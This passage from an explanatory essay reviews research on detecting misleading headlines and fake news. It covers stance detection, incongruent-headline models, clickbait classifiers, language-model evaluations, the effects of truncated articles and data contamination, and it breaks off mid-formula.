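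The third-placed system, from University College London, is the easiest to follow. It counts how often each of the 5,000 most common words occurs in the headline and in the body, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two texts, which is 0 if they share no words and approaches 1 as their vocabularies become alike. A small neural network uses these numbers to choose one of the four labels. The winning system, from Talos Intelligence, averages the output of a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees.

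In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (2018), Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues reran the three best systems, including their own team's, Athene. They also had five people label 200 pairs and combined the labels to estimate human performance. The table gives the F1 for each class.

| | Agree | Disagree | Discuss | Unrelated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
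| Talos (1st) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Athene (2nd) | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| University College London (3rd) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Five people, combined | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The systems came close to the human scores on every class except "disagree", in which the article contradicts the headline. This failure was hard to see in the official score, which gave a quarter of a point for separating related from unrelated pairs and another three quarters for the right stance on a related pair. A program that identified the unrelated pairs perfectly and answered "discuss" for all the others would have scored 0.833, ahead of the winner's 0.820.

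Hanselowski and colleagues found that the systems relied mostly on shared words. They often classified related pairs as unrelated if the two texts used synonyms, and predicted "discuss" when the text contained words like "reports" or "allegedly". They had few cues for "disagree" beyond words such as "hoax" and "false". The systems also scored lower on other material. When Hanselowski and colleagues trained the Talos system on the challenge data and tested it on readers' contributions to New York Times debates, its macro-F1 dropped from 0.58 to 0.37, and its F1 for "disagree" was zero.

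People found the distinctions difficult too. The five raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Without the unrelated pairs, kappa was only 0.22. So some of the systems' errors on the other three classes probably reflect doubtful labels.

Even a perfect stance detector would miss some misleading headlines. It would pass the headline that omits how few homes were affected, because the report on the 400 homes does *agree* that some tap water broke the legal limit. It also could not check the clickbait headline, which makes no claim to test.

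### BaitWatcher and the inserted paragraphs

Headline incongruence models try to predict directly whether a headline matches the body of its article. Early models were support vector machines with hand-made features. Later ones were recurrent neural networks, followed by networks that represent headings and paragraphs as nodes in a graph, according to *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* (2026). The larger networks need far more examples than people can label, so Park and colleagues generated artificial ones.

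The dataset draws on more than four million articles, nearly everything South Korean news outlets published between January 2016 and October 2017. Each incongruent example keeps an article's original headline but has paragraphs from another article in a similar news category inserted into its body. Unaltered articles served as congruent examples. The training set contained 1.7 million articles, half congruent and half incongruent, and the development and test sets had 100,000 each.

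Their best model, AHDE, works in four steps:

1. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, turns each paragraph into a list of numbers.
2. A second recurrent network goes through the paragraphs in both directions, so that each list also reflects the paragraphs around it.
3. The model compares every paragraph with the headline and gives it a weight. The weighted sum is a vector u_B for the whole body.
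4. It calculates the probability of a mismatch as σ(u_Hᵀ M u_B + b), where u_H is the vector for the headline, M is a table of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability.

The term u_Hᵀ M u_B multiplies numbers from the headline by numbers from the body, so the score, unlike a plain sum of word weights, can depend on the combination of the two.

Park and colleagues also tried scoring each paragraph separately against the headline and using the highest score for the article. This suits the artificial data, where a single paragraph from another article is enough to make an article incongruent. On the test set, AHDE had an accuracy of 90.4% and an ROC-AUC of 0.959. Scoring paragraphs separately lowered its accuracy to 89.5% but raised its ROC-AUC to 0.977. A decision-tree method using similarity features like those of the challenge winner had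 an accuracy of 67.7% and an ROC-AUC of 0.766.

The researchers then applied the trained models to 232,261 real articles from January to April 2018. A random sample contained too few incongruent headlines to evaluate the models, so they checked the highest-scoring articles by hand. When the models treated paragraphs separately, all of the top 25 articles had incongruent headlines, as did 82% of the top 250.

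These are good results for a tool that suggests articles to an editor, but they cover only 0.1% of the collection. Nobody knows how many incongruent headlines the model missed. If 1% of the articles had one, the collection would contain about 2,300, and the 205 that the researchers confirmed would be 9% of them.

Incongruent headlines made up half of the artificial data but only a tiny share of the real news. If we again assume that 1% of real headlines are incongruent, and that the model misclassifies 10.5% of both congruent and incongruent articles, as its test accuracy suggests, it would flag about 26,000 of the 232,261 articles at its normal threshold, and only 8% of those flags would be correct. Checking only the top 250 avoids this problem because it amounts to using a far stricter threshold.

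The mismatch also differs in kind, because every paragraph under the three tap water headlines is about lead and none comes from another story. A model trained to find text from another story is unlikely to give any of the three a high score. A model that processes the whole body could also learn a shortcut. An inserted paragraph clashes with its neighbours as well as with the headline, so the model could detect it without using the headline. Scoring each paragraph separately rules this out, which may be why the method did better on real articles. Park and colleagues did not test a model without the headline, which would have shown how much the shortcut matters.

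Readers also judge real headlines differently. In a survey, 100 people judged articles that the model had scored as incongruent. Some articles came from a conservative outlet and some from a liberal one, both with a poor reputation for accuracy. Liberal participants found the liberal outlet's headlines less incongruent than the conservative outlet's, while other participants saw little difference.

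### Clickbait classifiers

A clickbait classifier needs only the headline. Park and colleagues describe early approaches that trained a support vector machine on hand-picked linguistic patterns in headlines that people had labelled as clickbait or normal. Later work replaced these patterns with neural networks, and a Clickbait Challenge in 2017 applied the task to social media posts that link to articles.

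Such a classifier would probably flag "You won't believe what they found" and pass the other two headlines about tap water, which are worded like ordinary news. It would be just as likely to flag the clickbait headline if the article were excellent. Clickbait detection therefore measures writing style, and an organisation that treats a flag as a sign of falsehood will penalise lively headlines and miss sober, misleading ones.

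The style is common even at established outlets. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, coded 63,926 headlines that three Chinese outlets published between January and September 2026. They rated 6.8% of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, as using suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once, compared with 10.1% from China News Service and 17.2% from Jingchu Net. Among health headlines, the rate was 25.2%. These rates are much higher than the scarcity of incongruent headlines in the Korean sample would suggest, although the countries, years and definitions differ.

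### How well language models do

A large language model can be given a headline and its article and asked whether the headline misrepresents the article, so it needs no special training data. In 2024, Rony and colleagues asked three chatbots about 60 articles on health, science and business. Three people had labelled each headline, which counted as misleading if at least one of them thought it was.

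They report an accuracy of 88% for ChatGPT-4, the best of the three. Their own breakdown does not support that figure:

| Annotators who found the headline misleading | Headlines | ChatGPT-4 answered "misleading" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 1 |
| One of three | 10 | 2 |
| Two of three | 9 | 3 |
| All three | 18 | 15 |

By the stated rule, ChatGPT-4 was right on 42 of the 60 headlines, or 70%. By a majority vote of the annotators, it was right on 48, or 80%. It did well on clear cases and mostly answered "not misleading" on disputed ones. ChatGPT-3.5 erred the other way, calling 21 of the 23 undisputed headlines misleading.

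Newer models agree with people more closely on at least one small test. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) compared a system built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with the majority vote of three postgraduate students on 100 web pages. The correlation was above 0.8 on all four tasks, including spotting deceptive titles.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested omissions on a much larger scale in *What's Left Unsaid?*. They built a benchmark of 6,000 news previews, each a photograph with a headline, as on social media. GPT-4.1 described what someone would conclude from the preview alone and then from the full article. It labelled the preview misleading if the article substantially changed that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews, and the researchers kept only those on which both models agreed. They then tested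 open models that process images as well as text. Half of the 1,000 test previews are misleading.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% | 79% |
| OMGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 88% | 16% | 86% |

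The "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer. This made the small model flag more previews as misleading without making it much more accurate, and it made the large model worse. Fine-tuning the small model produced OMGuard, which matched the accuracy of a model almost thirty times its size. But on a real feed where 5% of previews were misleading, 22% of OMGuard's flags would be correct, compared with half of the large model's.

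Of the 500 misleading test previews, 323 were misleading because they left out background or conditions, as in the headline about the 400 homes. Outright contradiction is evidently a small part of the problem, at least in this collection.

Three people checked every label in the test set and agreed with 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. That probably overstates how well the labels match independent human judgement, because the checkers saw the model's answer first. Discarding the previews on which the two labelling models disagreed (up to 16%) also removed many of the borderline cases that ChatGPT-4 had difficulty classifying in the earlier experiment.

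Some of the headlines look more like photo captions. One reads "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square", above an article about a failed coup. Another places Bernie Sanders at a campaign event, above an article about anger at Wall Street. The benchmark may therefore partly test whether a model can detect that a caption does not summarise the story.

Slanted wording can also change how a model judges the event itself. Zhou and Zhang wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese language models to rate them on five-point scales. Compared with a neutral headline, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the rated severity of the event by 0.65 to 0.88 points. Positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

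Some bias is unavoidable when a model receives only a headline, because it has no other evidence of how serious the event was. Giving the models the article as well is a better test, and it reduced the bias by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines, a bias of 0.16 to 0.35 points remained even though the article contained the facts. The differences were published without confidence intervals, so the exact size of the remaining bias is uncertain.

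The models also rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading than neutral ones, by 0.33 to 1.06 points. Twenty people rated the headlines for the real events, and they also found those with a negative verb more misleading, by 0.76 points.

### How much harm misleading headlines do

Many people read a headline without reading the article. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, in which users shared 75% of news links without first clicking on them. Some may have read the article elsewhere, but most probably saw little more than the preview.

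The main estimate of the resulting harm concerns COVID-19 vaccines. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on what about 233 million US Facebook users saw. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), which comes from the university of two of the researchers, describes the method. The researchers showed participants the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of the effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine damages health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout, and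 combined each prediction with the link's number of views.

*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, reports an estimate that vaccine-sceptical links without a fact-checker's flag lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points. Flagged misinformation lowered them by 0.05 points, making the effect of the unflagged links 46 times as large.

The second figure is so small because few people saw the flagged stories, even though those stories were more persuasive per view. Vaccine links had 2.7 billion views in total, of which 0.3%, or 8.1 million, went to flagged stories. That is 0.035 views per user. A single exposure to misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points, so the effect per user is 0.035 × 1.5, or about 0.05 points.

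The most-viewed link was a mainstream report of a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article's text described the cause of death as uncertain, but its headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. The headline about the 400 homes has the same fault. A detector trained on publisher-level labels would have learned to classify the vaccine story as reliable.

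The figure of 46 reflects more than the harm of misleading headlines, because the larger group contains every unflagged link that encouraged scepticism. Some of these were probably false stories that fact-checkers never reached. The estimate also depends on extrapolating from 130 tested headlines to thousands of others, and on people's stated intentions to get vaccinated. A drop of 2.28 percentage points in those intentions among 233 million users would be 5.3 million people, but the researchers' exploratory estimate of vaccinations actually lost is at most 3 million.

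Goel and colleagues found a related pattern in Twitter posts by a panel of 1.6 million US users from May 2018 to November 2021. They identified mainstream articles that the same users tended to share alongside fake news. Narratives from false stories, such as vaccines causing disease, were significantly more common in these articles than in others from the same outlets. Even accurate articles could be useful to people promoting those narratives.

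Headlines that only withhold information seem to do less damage. Zhou and Zhang cite a large survey experiment from 2020 in which exposure to clickbait did not measurably increase polarisation, distrust or false recall. This is compatible with the vaccine results, because a headline implying that a vaccine is dangerous gives readers a belief about it, while one like "You won't believe what they found" mostly wastes their time.

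Researchers disagree about what should follow from the Facebook estimate. In a commentary published alongside it, *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention* (2024), van der Linden and Kyrychenko note that experts already define misinformation as false or misleading content. In Scientific American, the researchers behind the estimate argued for a definition that includes misleading headlines from mainstream outlets. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* objects to concluding that mainstream outlets should not publish vaccine-sceptical stories, arguing that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could deepen distrust of the media and public institutions.

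A fall in vaccination intentions does not prove that a headline misled anyone, because an accurate headline about a real side effect could have the same result. Comparing the headline with the body is a fairer test for a detector, since it would flag the story about the doctor and pass a well-supported report of a side effect. But it works only if the body contains the qualification missing from the headline. If the reporter leaves it out of both, the headline and body match, and the test does not flag the story.

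## What happens when part of the article is missing?

A paywall can have the same effect as a reporter leaving out a fact. If it hid the sentence about the uncertain cause of death in the vaccine story, the detector would receive a headline and a body that agree.

A detector gets the same text whether a paywall hid a sentence or the reporter never wrote it. The two cases need different treatment, because finding a complete copy of the page helps only if the sentence was hidden.

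### How articles lose text

| Cause | What the detector receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | The headline and a paragraph or two | The rest of the article |
| Scraping error | Part of the page, or a banner or error message | Anything, sometimes the whole article |
| Early version of a breaking story | A short first report | Facts that reporters add later |
| Social media post | The headline, a picture and perhaps one sentence | The whole body |
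| Input limit of the model | The first few hundred words | The end of every longer article |

An early breaking story is a borderline case. The publisher's text is complete, but it omits facts that nobody had yet established.

Scraping errors are common. *Yesterday's News* reports that, apart from plagiarism, they caused most of the duplicate texts in the collections behind misinfo-general. The duplicates included server error messages, website banners, podcast descriptions and one-line invitations to read the full blog post. Each would have carried its publisher's label, so a detector could have learned to treat one outlet's error message as a sign of reliable news.

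From 2019 onwards, the builders of the NELA collections replaced parts of their articles with repeated @ signs to avoid infringing copyright. The misinfo-general researchers extended this masking to all six years, so even the articles they kept have gaps.

The model's input limit is the easiest cause of missing text to overlook, because the software usually drops the extra text without warning. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. DeBERTa can process more, but the misinfo-general study still cut articles at 512 tokens, both for DeBERTa and for the large language models it tested.

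### What the detector loses

News reports usually begin with the event and give the attribution, quotations, denials and background later. For example, a report might open with a teacher's arrest over missing school funds, quote her lawyer in the fourth paragraph and mention in the last that police released her without charge. A detector that receives only the opening would classify the report without the lawyer's comments or the teacher's release.

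Losing quotations could also make an accurate article look fabricated. Horne and Adalı compared real, fake and satirical news and found that real articles were longer than fake ones and contained more quotations.

Some differences between real and fake articles appear only when the opening is compared with the ending. *FakeFlow* (Ghanem, Ponzetto and colleagues, 2021) divided articles into ten segments and counted the emotional words in each. The average fear score in fake articles fell from 0.265 in the first segment to 0.226 in the last, while in real articles it barely moved, from 0.254 to 0.250. The opening alone would reveal little of this difference. The clue is weak in any case, because a version of the model that used only emotional and similar features had a macro-F1 of 0.40.

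Verma's word-count detector shows how a cut can change a score. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that an article has m different tokens and that all of them have the same number before scaling. Scaling the vector to a length of one turns each number into 1/√m. If the learned weights of these tokens average w, the score is

z = b + m × w × (1/√m) = b + w√m

Cutting an article to a quarter of its different tokens halves the distance between z and b, even if the remaining words have the same average weight. For example, an accurate article with 300 different tokens, b = 1 and w√m = −4 has z = −3, which means a 5% probability that it is false. A fragment with 75 of those tokens has z = −1, or 27%. A nine-token headline has z = 0.3, or 58%, so the detector flags it. As the text gets shorter, the label depends more on b, which is the same for every article.

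The effect also depends on which part of the article is missing. The strongest clue for a detector trained on ISOT is the agency's name, which appears in the first line of a Reuters story. In a short fragment that keeps this line, the name has more weight in the vector because there are fewer other tokens, so the fragment may look more reliable than the whole story. A scraper that skipped the first line would have the opposite effect.

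### Length as a shortcut

A detector can also learn from the length of a text. In Ax-to-Grind, the Urdu collection described in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Other collections have the opposite pattern. In *LTCR* (2023), a collection of Chinese rumours and news, fake articles average 154 words and real ones 233. In PolitiFact++, described in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), human-written real articles are roughly ten times as long as human-written fake ones.

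Mean lengths can exaggerate the difference between fake and true articles. *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) reports means of 491 words for fake articles and 739 for true ones, but medians of 424 and 461. A minority of very long true articles accounts for most of the gap between the means.

If a detector had learned from Ax-to-Grind that short texts are real, it would tend to label a paywall preview of a fabricated story as real. A detector that had learned from PolitiFact++ that short texts are fake would tend to label a preview of an accurate story as fake.

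Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, measured how strongly pretrained models rely on text length, using customer reviews and sentence pairs instead of news. From the Yelp reviews, they kept only negative ones longer than 127 tokens and positive ones shorter than that, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. The model correctly labelled every test review that followed this pattern and mislabelled every one that reversed it, so its 56% accuracy on the full test set was the share of reviews that followed the pattern. Results were similar for Amazon reviews and one of the two sentence-pair tasks. On the other task, accuracy was 13% when the lengths were reversed.

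Real collections are less extreme, so the researchers also let the lengths of the two classes overlap:

| Overlap in length between the classes | Accuracy on all Yelp test reviews | Accuracy when lengths are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 0% |

These results come from single runs, but the trend is steady, and a similar one appeared for Amazon reviews. At 80% overlap the damage is modest. A developer can calculate the overlap for a news collection before training a detector, and a low overlap suggests that the detector may fail on fragments.

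### Experiments with partial text

Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, trained XLNet, a pretrained model, on different parts of each article. They used ReCOVery, a collection of COVID-19 news from publishers with very high or very low credibility, and Fake and Real News, which mostly covers US politics. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Input | ReCOVery | Fake and Real News |
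|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| Title and keywords (25% of the words) | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Keywords only (25% of the words) | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Title only | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| Author only | 77.0% | not available |

Labelling every article true would score 65% on the ReCOVery test set and 52% on the other test set, so titles carry a good deal of information about the label, though not necessarily about truth. An author's name reveals nothing about whether a particular story is accurate, yet it gave 77%, probably because ReCOVery's labels follow the publisher. The keyword results don't show how a detector would handle a preview either, because the software needs the whole article to choose the keywords.

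*Fake News Early Detection* (2019) describes a test closer to breaking news, in which the researchers gave their model the headline alone and then added one randomly chosen paragraph at a time. They published the scores only as a graph. In a separate test, features of the headline's newsworthiness gave about 70% accuracy, compared with about 88% for the full model on the whole article. Random paragraphs are a poor substitute for the text of a paywalled article or a first report, which nearly always includes the opening.

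Other experiments compared the opening with the whole article. In *Applying Automatic Text Summarization for Fake News Detection*, Hartl and Kruschwitz (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the first 512 tokens, and then on up to four overlapping parts of the article. With the extra parts, F1 rose from 0.914 to 0.921 on one half of FakeNewsNet and from 0.701 to 0.705 on the other, but neither change was statistically significant. On CT-FAN 21, which has four classes, macro-F1 rose significantly, but only from 0.395 to 0.406. Ghanem and colleagues found a larger difference, with 0.93 for BERT on 512 tokens and 0.97 for Longformer on 1,500, though the extra text may not be the only reason because the models differ.

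These results don't show that the opening is enough to judge a story, because all these detectors were tested on articles from the same collections as their training articles. House style is present in every paragraph, so a detector that relies on it loses little accuracy when the ending is missing.

Which part of an article to keep depends on the task. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) recommends keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens, which worked best on film reviews and Chinese news. For Indonesian news, *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) reports that keeping the first 70 tokens worked better than every other cut. Neither experiment involved judging whether articles were true. The opening of a news report may be the best guide to its subject but omit the evidence for its claims.

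Most of these experiments have a more basic limit. The researchers trained a new model for each kind of input, whereas a live system applies one detector, trained mostly on whole articles, to whatever arrives. Write A(full, cut) for the accuracy of a detector trained on full articles and tested on cut ones. The total loss has two parts:

A(full, full) − A(full, cut) = [A(full, full) − A(cut, cut)] + [A(cut, cut) − A(full, cut)]

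The first bracket is the information that the cut removes, about 13 points for titles in ReCOVery. The second is the performance lost when a detector gets texts unlike those it learned from, which none of these experiments measured.

*Taking a Stance on Fake News* (2019) comes closer, because it reports one model's results for inputs of different lengths. The model was tested on the Fake News Challenge, where the task is to classify how an article relates to a headline. Accuracy was 92.1% for pairs shorter than 129 tokens and 95.1% for pairs of 257 to 384 tokens. It was highest for pairs that nearly filled the 512-token limit and fell for longer ones, which the software had trimmed. However, the short articles had not been cut, and they may have differed from the others in more than length. There is therefore little direct evidence on how fake news detectors handle cut articles.

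### How benchmarks hide the problem

Researchers usually remove the shortest texts before they test a detector.

| Research | Texts removed |
|---|---|
| Kishi and colleagues | Articles without body text |
| Hartl and Kruschwitz, on FakeNewsNet | Entries without article information |
| Verma, on ISOT | Texts under 20 characters |
| *Yesterday’s News*, on misinfo-general | Texts under 16 tokens, or less than three times as long as their title |
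| Ghanem and colleagues, on their own test set | Articles under 30 words |
| *LTCR* | Texts under 80 words |

The misinfo-general researchers removed 3.08 million articles (43%), around half of which were duplicates. Another 840,000 failed the cleaning rules, which exclude texts that are very short, badly parsed or more than 20% masked. The published counts do not give a figure for each rule, so the number of very short articles is unknown. Cleaning removed 3% to 4% of the remaining articles from 2017 and 2018 but 16% to 17% from each later year, so broken texts are not rare in collections of this kind.

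These rules keep the worst inputs out of the test scores, and they also let many fragments through. A 40-word preview under a ten-word headline passes both of misinfo-general's length rules, and a classifier's errors on such previews are then hidden in an average over all articles.

### A truncation test

Anyone with a detector and some labelled articles can measure the effect directly:

1. Fix the detector and its threshold. Do not retrain it.
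2. Make five versions of each article: the full text, the headline with the first 75%, 50% and 25% of the body, and the headline alone.
3. Run the detector on every version, keeping the full article's correct label.
4. For each length, record F1 for the false class, the false-positive rate, and the share of articles whose label differs from the one they received at full length.

The ten articles and all the results below are invented. "Flag" means the detector labelled the text false, and "pass" means it labelled the text reliable.

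| Invented article | Correct label | Full | 75% | 50% | 25% | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herb cures diabetes | False | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Actor secretly jailed | False | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Ballots found in river | False | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Bank to close all branches | False | pass | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| School budget vote | Reliable | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
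| Striker changes clubs | Reliable | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Minister resigns | Reliable | pass | pass | pass | pass | flag |
| Study of vaccine side effects | Reliable | pass | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| Inquiry into police shooting | Reliable | pass | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| Volcano forces evacuation | Reliable | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |

| Measure | Full | 75% | 50% | 25% | Headline |
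|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the false class | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Labels that changed | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

When half the text is removed, F1 improves because the detector now catches the false bank story. However, it also wrongly flags the inquiry story, which doubles the false-positive rate. Accuracy stays at 80%, so it would not reveal either change. With headlines alone, the detector flags eight of the ten articles, yet F1 is only 0.08 lower than with the full text.

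A real test needs far more articles. With 200 reliable articles, a measured false-positive rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The input limit can also distort the test. If a model accepts 512 tokens and an article has 1,600, the 75% and 50% versions still exceed the limit, so the detector receives the same 512 tokens each time. Its labels cannot change until the 25% version, which has 400 tokens. Trimming every article to the model's limit before taking the percentages avoids this problem.

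Two more tests help find the cause. Removing the opening instead of the ending shows whether the detector depends on datelines and first lines. Training a second copy on the 25% versions gives A(cut, cut) in the formula above. If this copy does much better on fragments than the original, the fragments contain enough information and the original lacked training on them. If both do badly, the evidence is in the missing text, and it is better for the detector to abstain.

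### Complete articles that leave facts out

None of this helps with a complete article that omits something important. For example, an article might report that twelve patients died during a drug trial without mentioning that fourteen died in the placebo group. Every sentence would be true, so finding the omission requires information from outside the article.

Recent systems try to supply the missing information. OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), links an article to related news in a graph. A large language model considers each sentence alongside each related article and infers the intention behind any omission, and the system attaches this inference to the link between the two. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as text, so the detector can use what was omitted as well as the fact that something was.

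Both approaches depend on other coverage, which may not exist when a story is new. For such cases, *Reasoning About the Unsaid* tests using a language model to generate the omitted information from the article alone, either freely or guided by a list of eight types of omission. The model may invent a fact, and the detector would then mark the article down for omitting it. Every article omits most of what its reporter knew, so a system has to judge which omissions would change a reader's conclusion.

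*Latent Causal Void* cites research that turned real news into misinformation by removing facts step by step. A paywall or a faulty scraper can do the same by accident. When a detector flags such a fragment, it may have classified the text it received correctly, even though the full published article is not misinformation.

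## Do large language models avoid the problem?

A large language model may have information about a story that a cut-off article leaves out. It may also avoid the shortcuts that mislead trained detectors. In zero-shot use, the model isn't trained on labelled news, so it cannot learn from the labels that reliable articles come from Reuters. In several tests, language models did handle unfamiliar news better than trained detectors. The reason is harder to establish, because the test articles may have been in the web data used to train the language models.

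### Steady scores across datasets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran three open language models on the same four tests as their trained detectors. In the zero-shot version, each model received an article and an instruction the researchers had chosen from three candidates. In the few-shot version, it also received six labelled examples. The table gives the median F1 across the ten datasets, with the fine-tuned DeBERTa for comparison.

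| Model | Same dataset | Cross-dataset | Mixed training | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, zero-shot | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3 32B, few-shot | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.775 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.660 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3 8B, few-shot | 0.750 | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.715 |
| Zephyr 7B, zero-shot | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.620 | 0.615 |
| Zephyr 7B, few-shot | 0.645 | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
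| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.850 | 0.600 |

The zero-shot models' scores are steady partly because these models learn nothing from any of the datasets, so the four tests differ only in which articles the researchers used. The level of the scores is more informative. Qwen scored 0.77, while a DeBERTa model trained on another dataset scored 0.535. Even when DeBERTa was trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, Qwen did better on seven of the ten left-out datasets.

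DeBERTa is still well ahead on familiar data. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, found much the same on ten datasets in five languages, where small fine-tuned models often beat prompted models of seven to twelve billion parameters. A developer with labelled articles that closely resemble the incoming news therefore has good reason to train on them.

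The medians hide large differences between datasets. Zero-shot Qwen scored 0.94 on Cidii, the collection about Islam, and 0.86 on the Notre-Dame fire, but only 0.60 on LIAR-PLUS and 0.48 on articles about the war in Syria. A DeBERTa trained on the Syrian articles did no better, at 0.47, so the labels, which were produced partly automatically, may be at fault. Qwen scored 0.75 on ISOT, where a logistic regression scores 0.99. A lower score is expected from a model that has not learned ISOT's Reuters shortcut.

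Examples can teach a model such shortcuts. Llama's F1 on ISOT rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when its six examples came from ISOT. F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.63 when the examples came from the other nine datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues also tried choosing the six examples most similar to each article. This raised Qwen's score on Cidii from 0.87 to 0.97 but lowered Llama's on the Horne collection from 0.64 to 0.52, so similar examples do not reliably help either.

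Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B are small models from 2024 and 2023, and stronger ones have since replaced them. In *RAAR*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 on material chosen for its difficulty. Zero-shot F1 was between 0.78 and 0.86 on fake news articles, between 0.54 and 0.71 on tweets about conspiracy theories, and only 0.48 to 0.55 when the models sorted tweets about breaking events into rumours and non-rumours.

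A stronger model cannot fully solve the rumour task, because whether a tweet counts as a rumour depends on what anyone had confirmed when it appeared, and its wording rarely shows that. Liu and colleagues also gave the models labelled examples from other topics, matched by meaning, sentiment and style. The average F1 over the three tasks rose by 0.015 to 0.057, but the rumour scores changed by 0.02 at most. The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek probably understate their performance a little, because the researchers used these two models to decide which topics were difficult.

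### Results on publisher labels

On misinfo-general, the benchmark with publisher-level labels, zero-shot Llama 3 8B had an MCC of 0.25, lower even than the 0.33 that the fine-tuned detector scored on unfamiliar years. According to *Yesterday's News*, Llama needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor to label the whole collection, while each fine-tuned model took about 12.5 hours to train and test.

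The researchers then tried two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on a sample of about 28,000 articles spread across publishers and topics.

| Measure | Fine-tuned detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| F1, unreliable class | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| F1, reliable class | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

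These scores imply that the DeepSeek model caught about three quarters of the unreliable articles, while the fine-tuned detector caught a little under half. But the DeepSeek model also wrongly flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the reliable articles, compared with about a tenth for the detector. These are rough estimates. *Yesterday's News* attributes the gain to higher precision on unreliable articles, but that would require the share of unreliable articles in the sample to differ greatly from one model to the next.

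A higher MCC is an improvement, but the misinfo-general researchers doubt that it shows better generalisation. The models' written reasoning often referred to the people and outlets that an article quoted, and the models seemed to have already learned which of them were trustworthy. The dataset's masking did not remove every name that might identify an outlet.

Editors also use what they know about a news site, so it is reasonable for a detector to do the same. But this makes the test easier than live use, because a model trained on years of commentary about a well-known partisan site has no equivalent knowledge of a site that opened last month.

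### Has the model already seen the answers?

Data contamination occurs when a model's training text includes test items or information about them. It is hard to rule out for the results above. The newest items in the ten datasets of Dell'Oglio and colleagues date from 2021, and Llama 3 8B was trained on text up to March 2023. By then, the web contained many of the stories and articles debunking them.

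Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge the risk of memorization but think its effect is probably limited, because scores sometimes dropped when the examples came from another dataset. That argument is weak. Unhelpful examples can confuse a model even on articles it remembers, so we cannot tell from the drop how much it remembers.

A simple formula shows how much memory could matter. Suppose a model remembers the correct label for a share c of the test items and has an accuracy of a on the rest. Then:

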